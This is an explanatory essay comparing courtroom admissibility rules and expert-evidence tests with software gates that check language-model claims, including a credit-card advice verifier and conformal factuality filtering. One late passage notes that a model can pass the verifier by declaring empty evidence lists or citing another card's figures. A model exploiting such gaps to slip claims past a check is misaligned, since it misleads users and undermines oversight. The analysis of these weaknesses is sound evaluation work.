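# Lessons from courtroom admissibility rules for gating AI conclusions

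## How courts and AI systems filter what a decision-maker sees

Rules of evidence determine what information a court may use to settle a disputed fact. In common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, many of these rules are exclusionary, meaning they require a judge to keep information from the people who decide the case, even when it is directly relevant. Some AI developers now similarly place a check between a language model and the person who relies on it, and the check blocks any claim that fails. Common-law courts have about three centuries of experience with such filters, and there is a long record of argument about whether they help.

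A trial is meant to establish what happened, because a court can enforce rights correctly only if it applies the law to true facts. Yet common law courts hide some relevant facts from the decision-maker in order to get the facts right, which the Canadian legal scholar Dufraimont (2008), in *Evidence Law and the Jury*, calls "the evidence law puzzle". Most people, if asked to design a method for finding out the truth about a past event, would let the investigators see everything relevant and reason about it freely.

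Hearsay is the standard example. Suppose a witness would testify that a neighbour, who is not in court, said the defendant's car was outside the bank on the morning of the robbery. A detective would be careless to ignore that remark, but the jury will generally not hear it as proof of where the car was, because nobody can question the neighbour.

### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

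In a jury trial, the judge decides whether the jury may consider a piece of evidence (its admissibility). The jury then decides how much the evidence should count (its weight) and reaches a verdict. The jury is the fact-finder; in a trial without a jury, the judge also fills that role. A gate is a check that decides whether a claim or a piece of evidence reaches its audience. In a jury trial, the judge is the checker who operates the gate, and the jury is the reader. The proponent is the party that offers the evidence and must show that it is admissible.

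U.S. federal courts follow the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975. Rule 401 sets a very low bar for relevance. Evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the outcome (House Judiciary Committee, *Federal Rules of Evidence*, 2025). Rule 402 bars all irrelevant evidence and admits relevant evidence unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule excludes it.

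One exact way to define relevance uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the accused is guilty divided by its probability if the accused is innocent. Evidence is relevant if the ratio is anything other than 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* uses the example of a perpetrator who left type A blood at the scene and an accused who has the same type. If the accused is guilty, the match is certain. If the accused is innocent and half of the possible suspects have type A, the chance of a match is one half, so the ratio is 1.0/0.5 = 2. If only a quarter of them have it, the ratio is 4. Both matches are relevant, but the match on the rarer type has more probative value, which is the lawyers' term for how far evidence should move a reasonable person's belief. Someone who began with a 10% suspicion would end at about 18% in the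 first case and about 31% in the second.

Courts rarely have such numbers, and they admit some evidence whose ratio is 1. For example, a court would let the jury hear that the accused drove to a certain town on the day of a murder, even though this may fit the prosecution's story and the defence's story (he was visiting his mother) equally well.

Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when its probative value is substantially outweighed by the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion of the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay, wasted time or needless repetition. Because the danger must substantially outweigh the probative value, the rule favors admission when the two are roughly even.

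Some kinds of evidence must meet further conditions. For example, an expert may testify only if the method behind the opinion is reliable, a requirement associated with the Daubert test. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides whether such conditions are met. In making that decision, the judge may consider material that the jury could never see, because the rules of evidence, except those on privilege, do not apply. A hearing on whether a confession is admissible must take place where the jury cannot hear it. Admitting evidence does not settle how much weight it deserves, and the other side can still challenge it in front of the jury.

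Rule 104(a) does not state how sure a judge must be that the conditions for admitting evidence are met. In *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court set the standard at a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Judge Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the omission has caused problems, because many courts treated these conditions as questions of weight and left them to the jury. The committee, which Furman chairs and which drafts changes to the rules, has proposed adding a sentence that states the standard and puts the burden of meeting it on the party offering the evidence. The public can comment on the proposal until February 15, 2027, according to U.S. Courts.

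Rule 104(b) sets a weaker test for evidence that is relevant only if some other fact is true. For example, a threatening letter is evidence that its recipient was afraid only if she read it. The judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find that she read it, regardless of what the judge believes.

Under either test, the judge decides only whether the evidence meets the condition for admission. A judge who admits an expert's opinion, for example, has found that the method is probably reliable but has not decided whether the opinion is correct.

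### Free proof and its exceptions

Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian philosopher, wanted to abolish nearly all binding rules of this kind. He argued instead for free proof, the principle that the fact-finder should see all relevant evidence and judge it without technical rules. Twining (2019), in *Bentham’s Theory of Evidence*, presents the case for it as part of a design for a whole system of procedure. The system's main aim is what Bentham called rectitude of decision, the correct application of good law to true facts. People reach true facts by ordinary inference from evidence. How much a piece of evidence proves depends on the circumstances of the case, which no legislator can foresee, so any fixed rule will shut out some good evidence or let in some bad. Bentham therefore proposed to replace the rules with advice to judges. He would still have excluded evidence that was superfluous,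 or that would cause delay, expense or vexation out of proportion to its use.

Critics reply that Bentham cared too little about fair procedure and trusted officials too much. The American legal theorist Frederick Schauer answers him differently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A rule against hearsay sometimes excludes a reliable statement, but it still produces more correct verdicts overall if people who judge hearsay case by case make even more mistakes. Settling the dispute then requires comparing the two error rates, and nobody has strong evidence about either. Anyone who must choose between a fixed check on a model's output and a reader's own judgment faces the same comparison.

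James Bradley Thayer, an American scholar writing at the end of the nineteenth century, gave the account of evidence law that most lawyers still accept. He argued that courts should admit only logically probative evidence, and should admit all of it unless a clear ground of policy or law excludes it. On this view, evidence law is a collection of exceptions to free proof, each with its own justification, and whoever wants to exclude evidence must make the case for excluding it. Thayer thought the jury system had produced these exceptions.

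John Henry Wigmore, Thayer's student and the dominant American authority on evidence for decades, sorted the exceptions by purpose. Mirjan Damaška, a Yale scholar trained in continental European law, later supplied the simpler labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". Intrinsic rules, such as the rule against hearsay, exclude evidence to make findings more accurate. Extrinsic rules exclude it for some other purpose. They include the privilege that protects what a client tells a lawyer and the exclusion of evidence that the police obtained illegally. Dufraimont observes that only the intrinsic rules are puzzling, since it is easy to see why a court would give up some accuracy for the sake of another value. Some rules fit both categories. For example, courts reject coerced confessions both because they may be false and because officials should not extract them.

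Courts can also limit free proof without withholding evidence from the jury. In Canada, when the prosecution relies on an eyewitness identification that the defence disputes, the judge must caution the jury about it. In the United States, when evidence is admissible for one purpose but not another, Rule 105 requires the judge, if a party asks, to tell the jury to use it only for the proper purpose.

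Continental European courts have few intrinsic exclusions, mostly because of how they are organised. *An Outsider's View of Common Law Evidence* (Park, 1998) reviews Damaška's account of why. Lay people who take part in a continental trial deliberate with professional judges, so there is no separate jury to shield from misleading evidence. Judges who excluded an item as misleading would have to declare that they might be misled, and then forget what they had read. They also give written reasons for their decisions, whereas a jury returns a verdict without reasons, and common-law courts compensate by letting parties contest what the jury hears. Continental judges and officials assemble the evidence themselves over a series of hearings, which leaves time to track down an absent speaker. They are not always more lenient, and some insist on the original witness even when both parties would accept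 hearsay.

Intrinsic exclusion works best when the checker and the reader are separate. AI systems resemble jury trials more than continental courts in this respect, because software can drop a claim before the reader learns of it.

### A gate on a model's claims

Language models sometimes produce fluent but unsupported statements, and courts are now one of the best places to observe the result. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how AI models handle missing legal authority, cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving such "hallucinations", 1,264 of them from 2026. Wider use of AI and closer scrutiny may explain part of the growth. Judges have sanctioned lawyers and self-represented litigants for citing cases that do not exist, and some documented errors are in judges' own orders.

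A gate on model claims is a check between the model and the reader that determines whether a claim gets through. You can describe a gate by stating what enters it, who or what does the checking, what happens to a claim that fails, and who reads the result.

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, describes a gate for a system that recommends credit cards. An optimisation program computes the best set of cards for a household, and a language model writes the explanation. The gate receives a list of separate claims, each with the evidence, names and numbers that the model lists as its basis. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, compares those entries with the optimiser's output. In one illustration, the model produces a claim that a certain card beats another on restaurant spending. The program rejects the claim because the second card is not on the list of permitted names, and returns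 it to the model with that error message. The model gets one attempt at repair, after which the program drops whatever still fails and the user reads only the rest. Like expert testimony that a judge admits, a claim that passes the gate may still be false. The program checks the entries that the model listed but does not verify every fact in the prose.

In another design, from *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), formal rules reach a decision, such as "admitted" or "not admitted", and a model turns it into a friendly sentence. The surrounding program accepts the whole reply only if it contains the decision word. *The Brain That Goes Quiet* (2026) uses a language model as a gate that checks what enters a store of knowledge for later use, so the immediate reader is another piece of software. In a test on 16 cases, this gate blocked all 10 corrupted answers and admitted all 6 sound ones. This is thin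 evidence, because a gate that missed a quarter of such errors would still catch all ten about one time in eighteen, and the paper treats the result only as a sign that the gate operates.

The gate can withhold a claim that fails, send it back for repair, or show it with a warning, much as a judge cautions a jury about an eyewitness. The reader may be a user who wants an answer, a human overseer who has to decide whether to trust or stop a system, or another model that will act on what it receives.

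Every gate can let a wrong claim through (a false pass) or withhold a correct one (a false block). In the decision-word check, a simple search for "admitted" would produce a false pass if the letter wrongly said "not admitted", because that phrase contains the same word. *Hybrid AI Patterns* therefore recommends an exact comparison in a separate field. Gupta's program has produced false blocks by rejecting figures such as 2400.0 because the permitted list had 2400.00.

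A gate on claims checks whether a statement has support, while a filter on dangerous requests checks whether an answer would do harm. Such a filter could block accurate instructions for making a poison but let through a wrong annual fee for a credit card. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to resist attempts to get around the refusal, but Gupta notes that this safety training does not teach a model to cite only the data it was given. In the vocabulary of evidence law, a filter that blocks accurate but dangerous information is extrinsic, while a gate of Gupta's kind is intrinsic.

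### Where a trial and an AI system differ

The comparison between courts and AI systems is weakest in the procedures surrounding the gate. A trial has two opposed parties, and each has a reason to watch the judge's rulings. Under Rule 103, a party who thinks the judge wrongly admitted something must object promptly, on the record, and state the specific ground. A party whose evidence the judge excluded makes an "offer of proof", telling the court what the evidence would have shown. These steps create a public record of the ruling and the parties' reasons for disputing it, which a higher court can use to correct an error that affected a substantial right.

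Most AI gates lack the opposing parties and appeals that courts have. The model does part of a proponent's job by supplying a claim and its supporting references, but it has no client and no stake in the outcome. No one argues against the claim. Gupta's error message gives the model a reason for the rejection, and the second attempt is a little like an offer of proof, but the user sees neither and no one can appeal the decision to a higher authority.

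A wrongly accepted claim is more likely to be discovered than a wrongly rejected one, because a user who acts on a false claim may notice the mistake, while a user who never sees a correct claim has no reason to complain. A program also repeats its mistake whenever the same circumstances recur, which strengthens Bentham's complaint about fixed rules. A program that wrongly rejects 2400.0, for example, will do so every time until a developer notices.

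How much these differences matter depends on why a court excludes evidence. The usual reasons fall into five groups. The evidence may be unreliable. The fact-finder may misjudge it, by giving it too much weight or by condemning a person because of it. It may take more time and attention than it is worth. The party it hurts may have had no fair chance to challenge it. Or the court may want to influence behavior, for example by pushing lawyers to find the first-hand witness, or to protect another interest, such as a client's freedom to speak openly to a lawyer.

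## Reliability tests for expert evidence, and how well judges apply them

Courts have developed their most detailed reliability tests for expert witnesses. Jurors have a lifetime of practice in judging accounts like an eyewitness's, but few could reach or check an expert's conclusion themselves. American courts have changed their test for expert evidence several times since 1923, and following one expert opinion through every version is the easiest way to see what each change added.

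The opinion comes from *General Electric v. Joiner*, a lawsuit by a man who blamed his small-cell lung cancer on exposure to polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of industrial chemicals. His experts reviewed published research, interviewed him, examined his medical records and concluded that PCBs had promoted his cancer. *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (National Academies, 2025), a chapter of a reference manual for federal judges, describes the research they used. In one study, infant mice exposed to PCBs developed a different kind of cancer, but researchers could not replicate the result in adult mice or other species. The experts also relied on four studies of human populations. Two found no statistically significant link between PCBs and cancer, and a third did not mention PCBs. The fourth found a significant link, but its subjects had also been exposed to other carcinogens.

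### Frye and Daubert

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court refused to admit the result of an early lie detector test that measured changes in blood pressure. The court required a scientific method to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Under this standard, a judge in effect estimates how many scientists accept the method instead of evaluating the science. Critics objected that acceptance is hard to measure, and that a new method may be reliable well before most scientists accept it.

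Whether the PCB opinion passes *Frye* depends on how the judge describes the method. Scientists accept reviewing published studies as a way to find out whether a chemical causes cancer. Fewer would accept inferring the cause of a human lung cancer from a different cancer in infant mice.

The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Families claimed that Bendectin, a drug against nausea in pregnancy, had caused birth defects, and the trial judge had excluded their experts under *Frye*. The Supreme Court held that Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, did not make general acceptance the only test. A judge must find that the expert's reasoning is reliable, and the Court listed five things to consider:

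- whether anyone has tested the theory or technique, or could test it
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards control how people use it
- how far scientists in the field accept it

The list is flexible, and no single factor is decisive. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that the decision would require judges to become "amateur scientists".

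The factors suit a repeatable technique better than a single argument. A laboratory can measure a blood test's error rate by running the test on samples with known contents, but nobody can measure the error rate of a judgment that five particular studies together prove causation. Peer review has a similar limit, because the reviewers of the PCB studies approved each study but never saw the conclusion the experts drew from them.

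The Bendectin families lost again when their case went back to the appeals court. Their experts had done the relevant research for the lawsuit and had neither published it nor explained their method. The court said it had only "the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability", and that this was not enough. Experts who had done no research independent of the lawsuit could still qualify, but they had to point to some objective source, such as a published article, to show that their method was sound.

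### Joiner and Kumho Tire

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court had told judges to evaluate an expert's methods and not the conclusions. The PCB case, which reached the Court in 1997, exposed the weakness of that instruction, because the experts' method of reviewing studies was sound and the problem was their conclusions. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is too wide an "analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. It went through the studies one at a time, found that none supported the opinion and that only the experts' say-so connected the two, and upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the opinion.

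Justice Stevens dissented from this part of the decision. He thought it was acceptable science for the experts to rely on the "weight of the evidence", meaning all the studies together along with the patient's history. He had a point about method, because several small studies that each fall short of statistical significance can together provide good evidence if their results point in the same direction. A checker who tests every item separately will therefore block some sound conclusions. However, combining studies does not make one that never mentions PCBs more useful as evidence.

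The Court also held in *Joiner* that an appeals court should overturn a trial judge's decision on whether to admit an expert's testimony only for an abuse of discretion. Two judges can therefore reach opposite results on similar evidence, and both rulings can stand.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the reliability requirement from science to all expertise. A tire expert wanted to testify that a defect had caused a tire to fail. He used a four-factor test of his own to rule out other causes, such as underinflation, even though some of the factors pointed to improper inflation. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony. An expert must show in court the same "level of intellectual rigor" that experts in the field show in their ordinary work. How a judge checks this depends on the field. For a perfume tester who can tell 140 odors apart at a sniff,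 the judge might ask whether other testers would recognise the witness's preparation as adequate.

### What Rule 702 requires now

A 2000 amendment incorporated the three decisions into Rule 702. The witness must be qualified, and the party offering the testimony must meet four other conditions.

| Part of Rule 702 | What the proponent must show | The PCB opinion |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The expert's knowledge will help the fact-finder | Passes: jurors do not know from experience whether PCBs promote lung cancer |
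| (b) | The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data | Doubtful: there were five studies, but one did not mention PCBs |
| (c) | The testimony comes from reliable principles and methods | Passes: scientists routinely review published studies |
| (d) | The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case | Fails: the studies did not support the conclusion about this man's cancer |

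Part (b) requires the expert to have enough information. In *Stephens v. Union Pacific Railroad*, two experts blamed a man's cancer on asbestos his father had carried home on his work clothes. The court rejected their opinions because neither expert knew how much asbestos the father had been exposed to at work, or whether any had reached the son.

Part (d) took its present form in December 2023. It used to require that "the expert has reliably applied" the methods. The new wording focuses on the opinion itself, to stop experts from claiming more than their analysis supports. The PCB experts, for example, could have defended the narrower statement that infant mice exposed to PCBs had developed cancer.

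The 2023 amendment also wrote the more-likely-than-not standard into Rule 702, because many courts had been leaving parts (b) and (d) to the jury as questions of weight. The *Daubert* opinion had encouraged this mistake by describing cross-examination and contrary evidence as the proper means of attacking "shaky but admissible evidence". Some judges took this as permission to admit shaky opinions, but the passage concerns evidence that has already met the test. Experts for both sides can meet the test and still contradict each other in front of the jury.

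### Testing a method and testing its use

Under part (c), a judge decides whether a method works in general, and under part (d), whether the expert used it properly in this case. Peruzzi and Cevolani (2024), in *The gatekeeper's dilemma*, argue that if she stops after the first question, she will let misused methods through, because almost any method sounds reliable if described broadly enough. If she goes on to the second, they argue, she will often find that the field has no agreed rule for answering it.

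An antitrust case against American Express illustrates the problem. The company's economist used a statistical technique that separates cause from correlation using an extra variable, called an instrument. The technique gives misleading results if the instrument is only weakly correlated with the supposed cause, and the government argued that this one was too weak. The judge found that economists had not agreed on a threshold for how strong the correlation must be. He admitted the testimony because courts and economists accept regression analysis in general.

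In *Concord Boat v. Brunswick*, the appeals court went further and excluded an economist's testimony. Boat builders had accused an engine maker of using unfair discounts to keep out competitors. The builders' economist used a standard model of a two-firm market to conclude that each firm would have had half the market under fair competition. The engine maker objected that the model assumes identical products and costs, while real engines and their makers differ. Economists often use the model where its assumptions do not strictly hold, and no rule sets how far a market can depart from them.

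A judge who stops checking too early lets unreliable evidence through. One who keeps checking without an agreed standard can wrongly admit or wrongly exclude evidence, and she will block sound work if she insists on a standard the field does not have. The 2023 amendment requires judges to keep checking but cannot supply the missing standards. Peruzzi and Cevolani accept that some fields do have standards. DNA laboratories, for example, follow detailed protocols, and a judge can ask whether the laboratory kept to them.

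Judges can see some misapplications without any rule, so the dilemma is less severe than it sounds. The engine maker in *Concord Boat* already had about 75% of the market before it began the disputed conduct, yet the economist's model attributed all of its share above 50% to that conduct. A judge needs no training in economics to see the conflict. The problems with the study that did not mention PCBs and the tire expert who set aside his own warning signs are just as visible. In each case the judge can compare the conclusion with the basis the expert gave for it, which is much easier than deciding how strong an instrument has to be.

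### Can judges tell sound methods from unsound ones?

For *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000), Kovera and McAuliff gave judges descriptions of an expert's psychology research, varying whether the study had a design flaw and whether a peer-reviewed journal had published it. Only 17% of the judges said they would admit the evidence, and neither factor affected their decisions.

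These judges were strict, but they did not separate good studies from bad ones. If a judge is as likely to admit a flawed study as a valid one, the likelihood ratio of admission is 1, and the jury learns nothing from a study's admission about whether it is sound.

Judges with training in science rated the valid study higher than untrained judges did, and rated a study with a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) lower. But they were no better at spotting a missing control group or the risk that an experimenter's expectations had influenced the outcome. The judges read written descriptions, without an opposing lawyer to point out the flaws, so the experiment probably understates what judges can do in a contested hearing.

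*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges about the *Daubert* factors. The judges found general acceptance the most useful. They had a strikingly poor understanding of error rates and of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to a test that could prove it wrong.

Judges may also use an expert's discipline as a shortcut. In 575 contested federal rulings from 2015 to 2018, judges admitted without limits 67% of the evidence from natural scientists and 46% of that from social scientists. The gap was still 19 percentage points after adjustment for differences among the experts, judges and cases. Judges may be prejudiced in favour of laboratory science, or the natural scientists may have offered better evidence. It is unclear which, because nobody graded the evidence independently.

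More recent results are more favourable to judges. CSAFE (2025), an American research centre for forensic statistics, summarises a survey of 164 judges from 39 states who had attended courses at the National Judicial College. On average they underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than lay people, lawyers and even some forensic practitioners did. They ranked DNA evidence as the most reliable and bite marks and shoeprints as the least. Judges with more training also reported excluding a larger share of the evidence. That does not show that they excluded the right evidence, and judges who seek out courses may differ from those who do not. The comparison with lay people still matters because juries are made up of lay people.

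### Does the choice of test matter?

Many states adopted *Daubert* for their own courts and others kept *Frye*, so researchers can compare the two standards. *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (Cheng and Yoon, 2005) does this by examining defendants' decisions to move cases from state to federal court, where *Daubert* applies. Defendants can often do this when the plaintiff is a citizen of another state. If defendants think *Daubert* keeps out more of the plaintiffs' experts, those sued in a *Frye* state have a reason to move their cases until that state adopts *Daubert*.

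Connecticut switched from *Frye* to *Daubert* in 1997, while New York kept *Frye*. Cheng and Yoon calculated the share of injury and similar lawsuits that defendants moved to federal court in Connecticut and in five nearby New York counties. From the three years before the switch to the three years after 1997, the average share went from about 0.31% to 0.30% in Connecticut and from about 0.57% to 0.70% in the New York counties. Connecticut's rate therefore fell relative to New York's, as expected if defendants saw *Daubert* as stricter. But there was only one figure per region per year, and the difference was not statistically significant. A larger comparison of eight *Daubert* states with eight *Frye* states also found no significant effect. Cheng and Yoon concluded that the choice of test makes no practical difference, and that educating judges might do more than changing the rule.

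Jurs and DeVito (2013), in *The Stricter Standard*, analyzed about four million cases and reached the opposite conclusion. In 13 states that kept *Frye*, defendants moved more cases to federal court after the federal courts adopted *Daubert*. When states later adopted *Daubert*, defendants moved fewer. Jurs and DeVito also argue that Cheng and Yoon miscounted cases, and that the Connecticut result becomes significant after correction.

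The two studies give strong evidence that defendants saw a difference between the tests. But they measure what defence lawyers expect from a court, not how judges rule, and a stricter test can still exclude the wrong experts.

Other measures mostly show small effects at the state level. Helland and Klick, in *Does Anyone Get Stopped at the Gate?* (2012), used a large set of state lawsuits to examine whether parties hired different kinds of experts after their state adopted *Daubert*. They found very little sign of change in the experts' observable characteristics, even in cases about defective products. Groscup and colleagues, in *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2002), studied 693 appellate decisions in criminal cases and, according to Cheng and Yoon, found no significant effect on how often courts admitted experts. Judges wrote more about reliability after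 *Daubert* but said little about its new factors.

Federal judges limited or excluded expert testimony in civil trials more often after *Daubert*. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) reports surveys that asked federal judges, before and after the ruling, about their most recent civil trial with an expert. The share who had limited or excluded some expert testimony rose from 25% in 1991 to 41% in 1998. The true increase may be larger, because the surveys left out cases in which the judge had excluded every expert. The judges' reasons mostly predated *Daubert*. Among those who excluded any testimony, 47% said it was irrelevant, 42% said the witness was unqualified, and 40% said the testimony would not help the jury. Fewer than 2% cited an error rate or an untestable theory.

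Together, these results suggest that *Daubert* made judges more suspicious of experts without giving them a new way to evaluate methods. Cheng and Yoon note that the decision may have alerted judges to bad science even in *Frye* states. If so, comparing states would show little difference even if *Daubert* had a large effect.

### Do parties bring better evidence?

Defenders of gatekeeping can argue that it improves the evidence juries hear even when judges exclude no one, because a lawyer who expects a challenge may hire a more careful expert or drop a weak one. Counting exclusions would miss this effect. Krafka and colleagues found some support for this argument in a 1999 survey of lawyers. 48% said that because of *Daubert* they examined their own experts' credentials more closely, 40% were more involved in preparing the testimony, and 22% hired experts earlier. About a third said their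 approach had not changed much.

It is harder to show that the evidence improved. A lawyer's involvement can make testimony more rigorous, or only more persuasive. In both 1991 and 1998, judges said the most frequent problem was experts becoming advocates for the side that hired them. At about the same time as the gate, a separate 1993 reform generally required experts to set out their opinions and reasons in a written report before trial. Of the judges with experience of these reports, 45% said the reports discouraged experts from straying outside their field. Some of the improvement that lawyers credit to the gate may therefore come from these reports.

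### When a reliability gate helps

A reliability gate improves decisions only if the checker judges methods better than the reader does. Suppose that 70 of 100 expert opinions are sound, and that a jury without a gate would believe 90% of the sound ones and half of the unsound ones. The jury would wrongly reject 7 opinions and wrongly accept 15, making 22 mistakes. If a judge first admitted 90% of the sound opinions and a third of the unsound ones, and the jury treated the admitted opinions as before, about 13 sound opinions would go unused and the jury would accept 5 unsound ones, reducing the total to about 18. A judge who admitted 17% of each kind, as in Kovera and McAuliff's experiment, would raise the total to about 62.

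These numbers are invented, and they assume that the judge and the jury make mistakes independently. If the only bad opinions the judge excludes are ones the jury would have rejected anyway, screening prevents no mistakes and still excludes some sound evidence. Similarly, a checker for AI conclusions is useful only if it catches errors that the reader would miss.

The checker can know less than the expert and still meet this condition. The judges in the CSAFE survey probably meet it for forensic evidence, where they are less overconfident than lay people. There is much less reason to think that judges meet it for flaws in the design of a psychology experiment. A program that gates a model's claims by comparing figures with their sources may be more dependable than a hurried user. But a program that judges whether an argument is scientifically sound could easily be less dependable than a specialist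 who reads the answer.

Courts have ways to help judges assess expert evidence, though they make limited use of some of them. Federal judges can appoint their own expert, but 74% of those in the 1998 survey never did. Peruzzi and Cevolani doubt that this would help much in economics, because a neutral expert has no agreed rule to apply either. Baker (2025), in *Statistical Learning Can Help the Judiciary Fulfill Its Gatekeeping Role*, proposes changing the evidence instead, by having experts replace conventional statistical models with data-driven algorithms. This could leave fewer of the expert's own choices for the judge to review.

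## How model claims are checked before release

A judge who screens an expert's opinion asks whether it rests on enough data, whether the method is reliable and whether the conclusion follows. Most checks on a model's claims address only one such question. A program can compare a claim with a record, delete claims that score below a cutoff, or verify a formal proof, and another model can assess the claim. All of these checks apply to what a model has already written, whereas some systems filter the evidence before a model reasons from it.

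### Matching claims to a record

VerityGate, Gupta's gate for credit card advice, relies on the output of the optimisation program that picks the cards. Software turns this output into a list of evidence entries, typically 14 to 22 of them, each with an identifier and a type. One entry might record which card earns the most on groceries, and another how much a household has to spend before a card's annual fee pays for itself. The model must declare a type for each claim as well as listing the entries, names and numbers behind it, and the checking program applies four tests:

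1. Every evidence entry that the claim cites must exist.
2. Every name must be on a list of permitted names.
3. Every number must match a permitted number character for character, except that 0, 1, 2 and 3 always pass.
4. The claim must cite the right type of evidence. For example, a comparison of two cards must cite an entry that records which card wins a category.

One of Gupta's example claims is that a card called us-bank-altitude-go earns $1,031.00 and has no annual fee. The model labels this a claim about fees and cites entry 5. That entry exists and concerns fees, the card is on the list of names, and 1031.00 is on the list of numbers, so the claim reaches the user. The rejected restaurant comparison fails only the name check. Its evidence exists and has the right type, and its figure of $691.60 is a permitted number.

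Gupta tested three models on 150 combinations of household and goal, before and after one attempt at repair.

| Model | Claims that pass, before repair | Claims that pass, after repair | Verified claims per explanation, before | Verified claims per explanation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | 6.67 |

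Repair clearly raised the pass rate for GPT-4o mini, raised it slightly for Sonnet, and did not measurably raise it for Llama. But Llama and Sonnet then delivered fewer verified claims to the user, because they responded to the error messages partly by writing less. A developer who watched only the pass rate would miss this loss. GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern when Gupta gave it a short summary instead of the full record. Its pass rate before repair rose to 26.1%, but the user received only 1.29 verified claims per explanation. Even with the full record and a repair attempt, about a quarter of its explanations contained no verified claims.

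All 841 of Sonnet's claims that still failed after repair broke the rule on evidence types. Only one of them also contained a number that was not on the list, and none cited a name or an entry that did not exist. The low pass rates therefore do not mean that the models invented half of what they wrote. In a smaller rerun, 138 of the 139 claims that broke the type rule cited evidence of the wrong type. A model might justify a fee by citing the entry on which card wins a category. The original prompt never told the models which type each claim needed. Three human raters looked at 25 rejections of this kind, and a majority agreed with the program on 22. The program was therefore usually right to reject the citation, but a claim with a wrong citation can still be true.

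Other rejections are plainly mistakes. In a separate sample of 25 claims, all three raters accepted four that the program had rejected. The program rejected them mainly because it treated numbers with different trailing zeros, such as 2400.0 and 2400.00, as different. A developer can fix this by comparing numbers by value instead of character by character.

The program also passed a claim that all three raters rejected. The sentence mentioned "general purchases", which was not a permitted name, but the model had left its lists empty, so the program had nothing to check. A model can therefore get a claim through by declaring less. The program also compares each number with one list for the whole explanation, without checking which card the number belongs to, so a claim that credited one card with another card's earnings could pass all four tests.

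Matching a claim to a record checks whether the claim uses the data that the system supplied. One processor core can check about 88,000 explanations a second, and the result is the same every time. The check does not detect errors in the supplied data, so if the optimiser has an outdated annual fee, the program will pass the outdated fee and reject the correct one.

### Statistical thresholds

When a model writes a biography or answers a general question, there is often no record to check it against. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed deleting the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong. Their method uses answers people have already graded to decide how much to delete. They called it conformal factuality, after conformal prediction, a general technique for attaching an error rate to a predictor without knowing how it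 works.

In this method, a model first splits an answer into sub-claims that can be checked separately. Each sub-claim then gets a score, for example by asking the model the same question five more times and counting how many of the new answers contain the sub-claim, on the theory that correct claims recur more often than made-up ones.

Next, people mark the sub-claims in a set of calibration answers as true or false. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest cutoff at which every remaining sub-claim is true. Suppose an answer has four sub-claims with scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and only the one that scored 2 is false. The cutoff has to be just above 2, which removes the false sub-claim but also the true one that scored 1.

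Every calibration answer now has its own lowest safe cutoff, and the developer has to choose a single cutoff for future answers. For *n* calibration answers and a tolerated error rate of α, the developer sorts the cutoffs from smallest to largest and picks the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration answers and a tolerated error rate of 10%, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the developer uses the 90th smallest cutoff.

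This works because the model's next answer also has a lowest safe cutoff, even though nobody has marked the answer to find it. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its cutoff is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the 99 known cutoffs from lowest to highest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, the developer's cutoff is at least as strict as the new answer needs, and every sub-claim that survives is true.

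In general, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(every surviving sub-claim is true) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

With 99 calibration answers, the probability therefore lies between 90% and 91%. The number of answers also limits how strict the guarantee can be. With 99 answers, the strictest guarantee is 99%, which uses the largest cutoff. A stricter guarantee requires either more marked answers or deleting everything.

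The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and the new question were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption fails if users start asking about different subjects or the developer switches models.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are random, although the filter would then have to delete far more to reach the same level. The method therefore supplies a known error rate, one of the *Daubert* factors.

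However, the error rate is an average over many answers, so it can be much higher for some kinds of question. Suppose nine in ten questions are about famous people and the rest are about obscure ones. If 94% of the filtered answers about famous people are error-free, but only 54% of those about obscure people are, 90% of all filtered answers are still error-free. A reader who asks about an obscure person gets much less protection than the guarantee suggests. To address this, *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues with guarantees that hold across subgroups of questions, and *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) sets a separate guarantee for each group.

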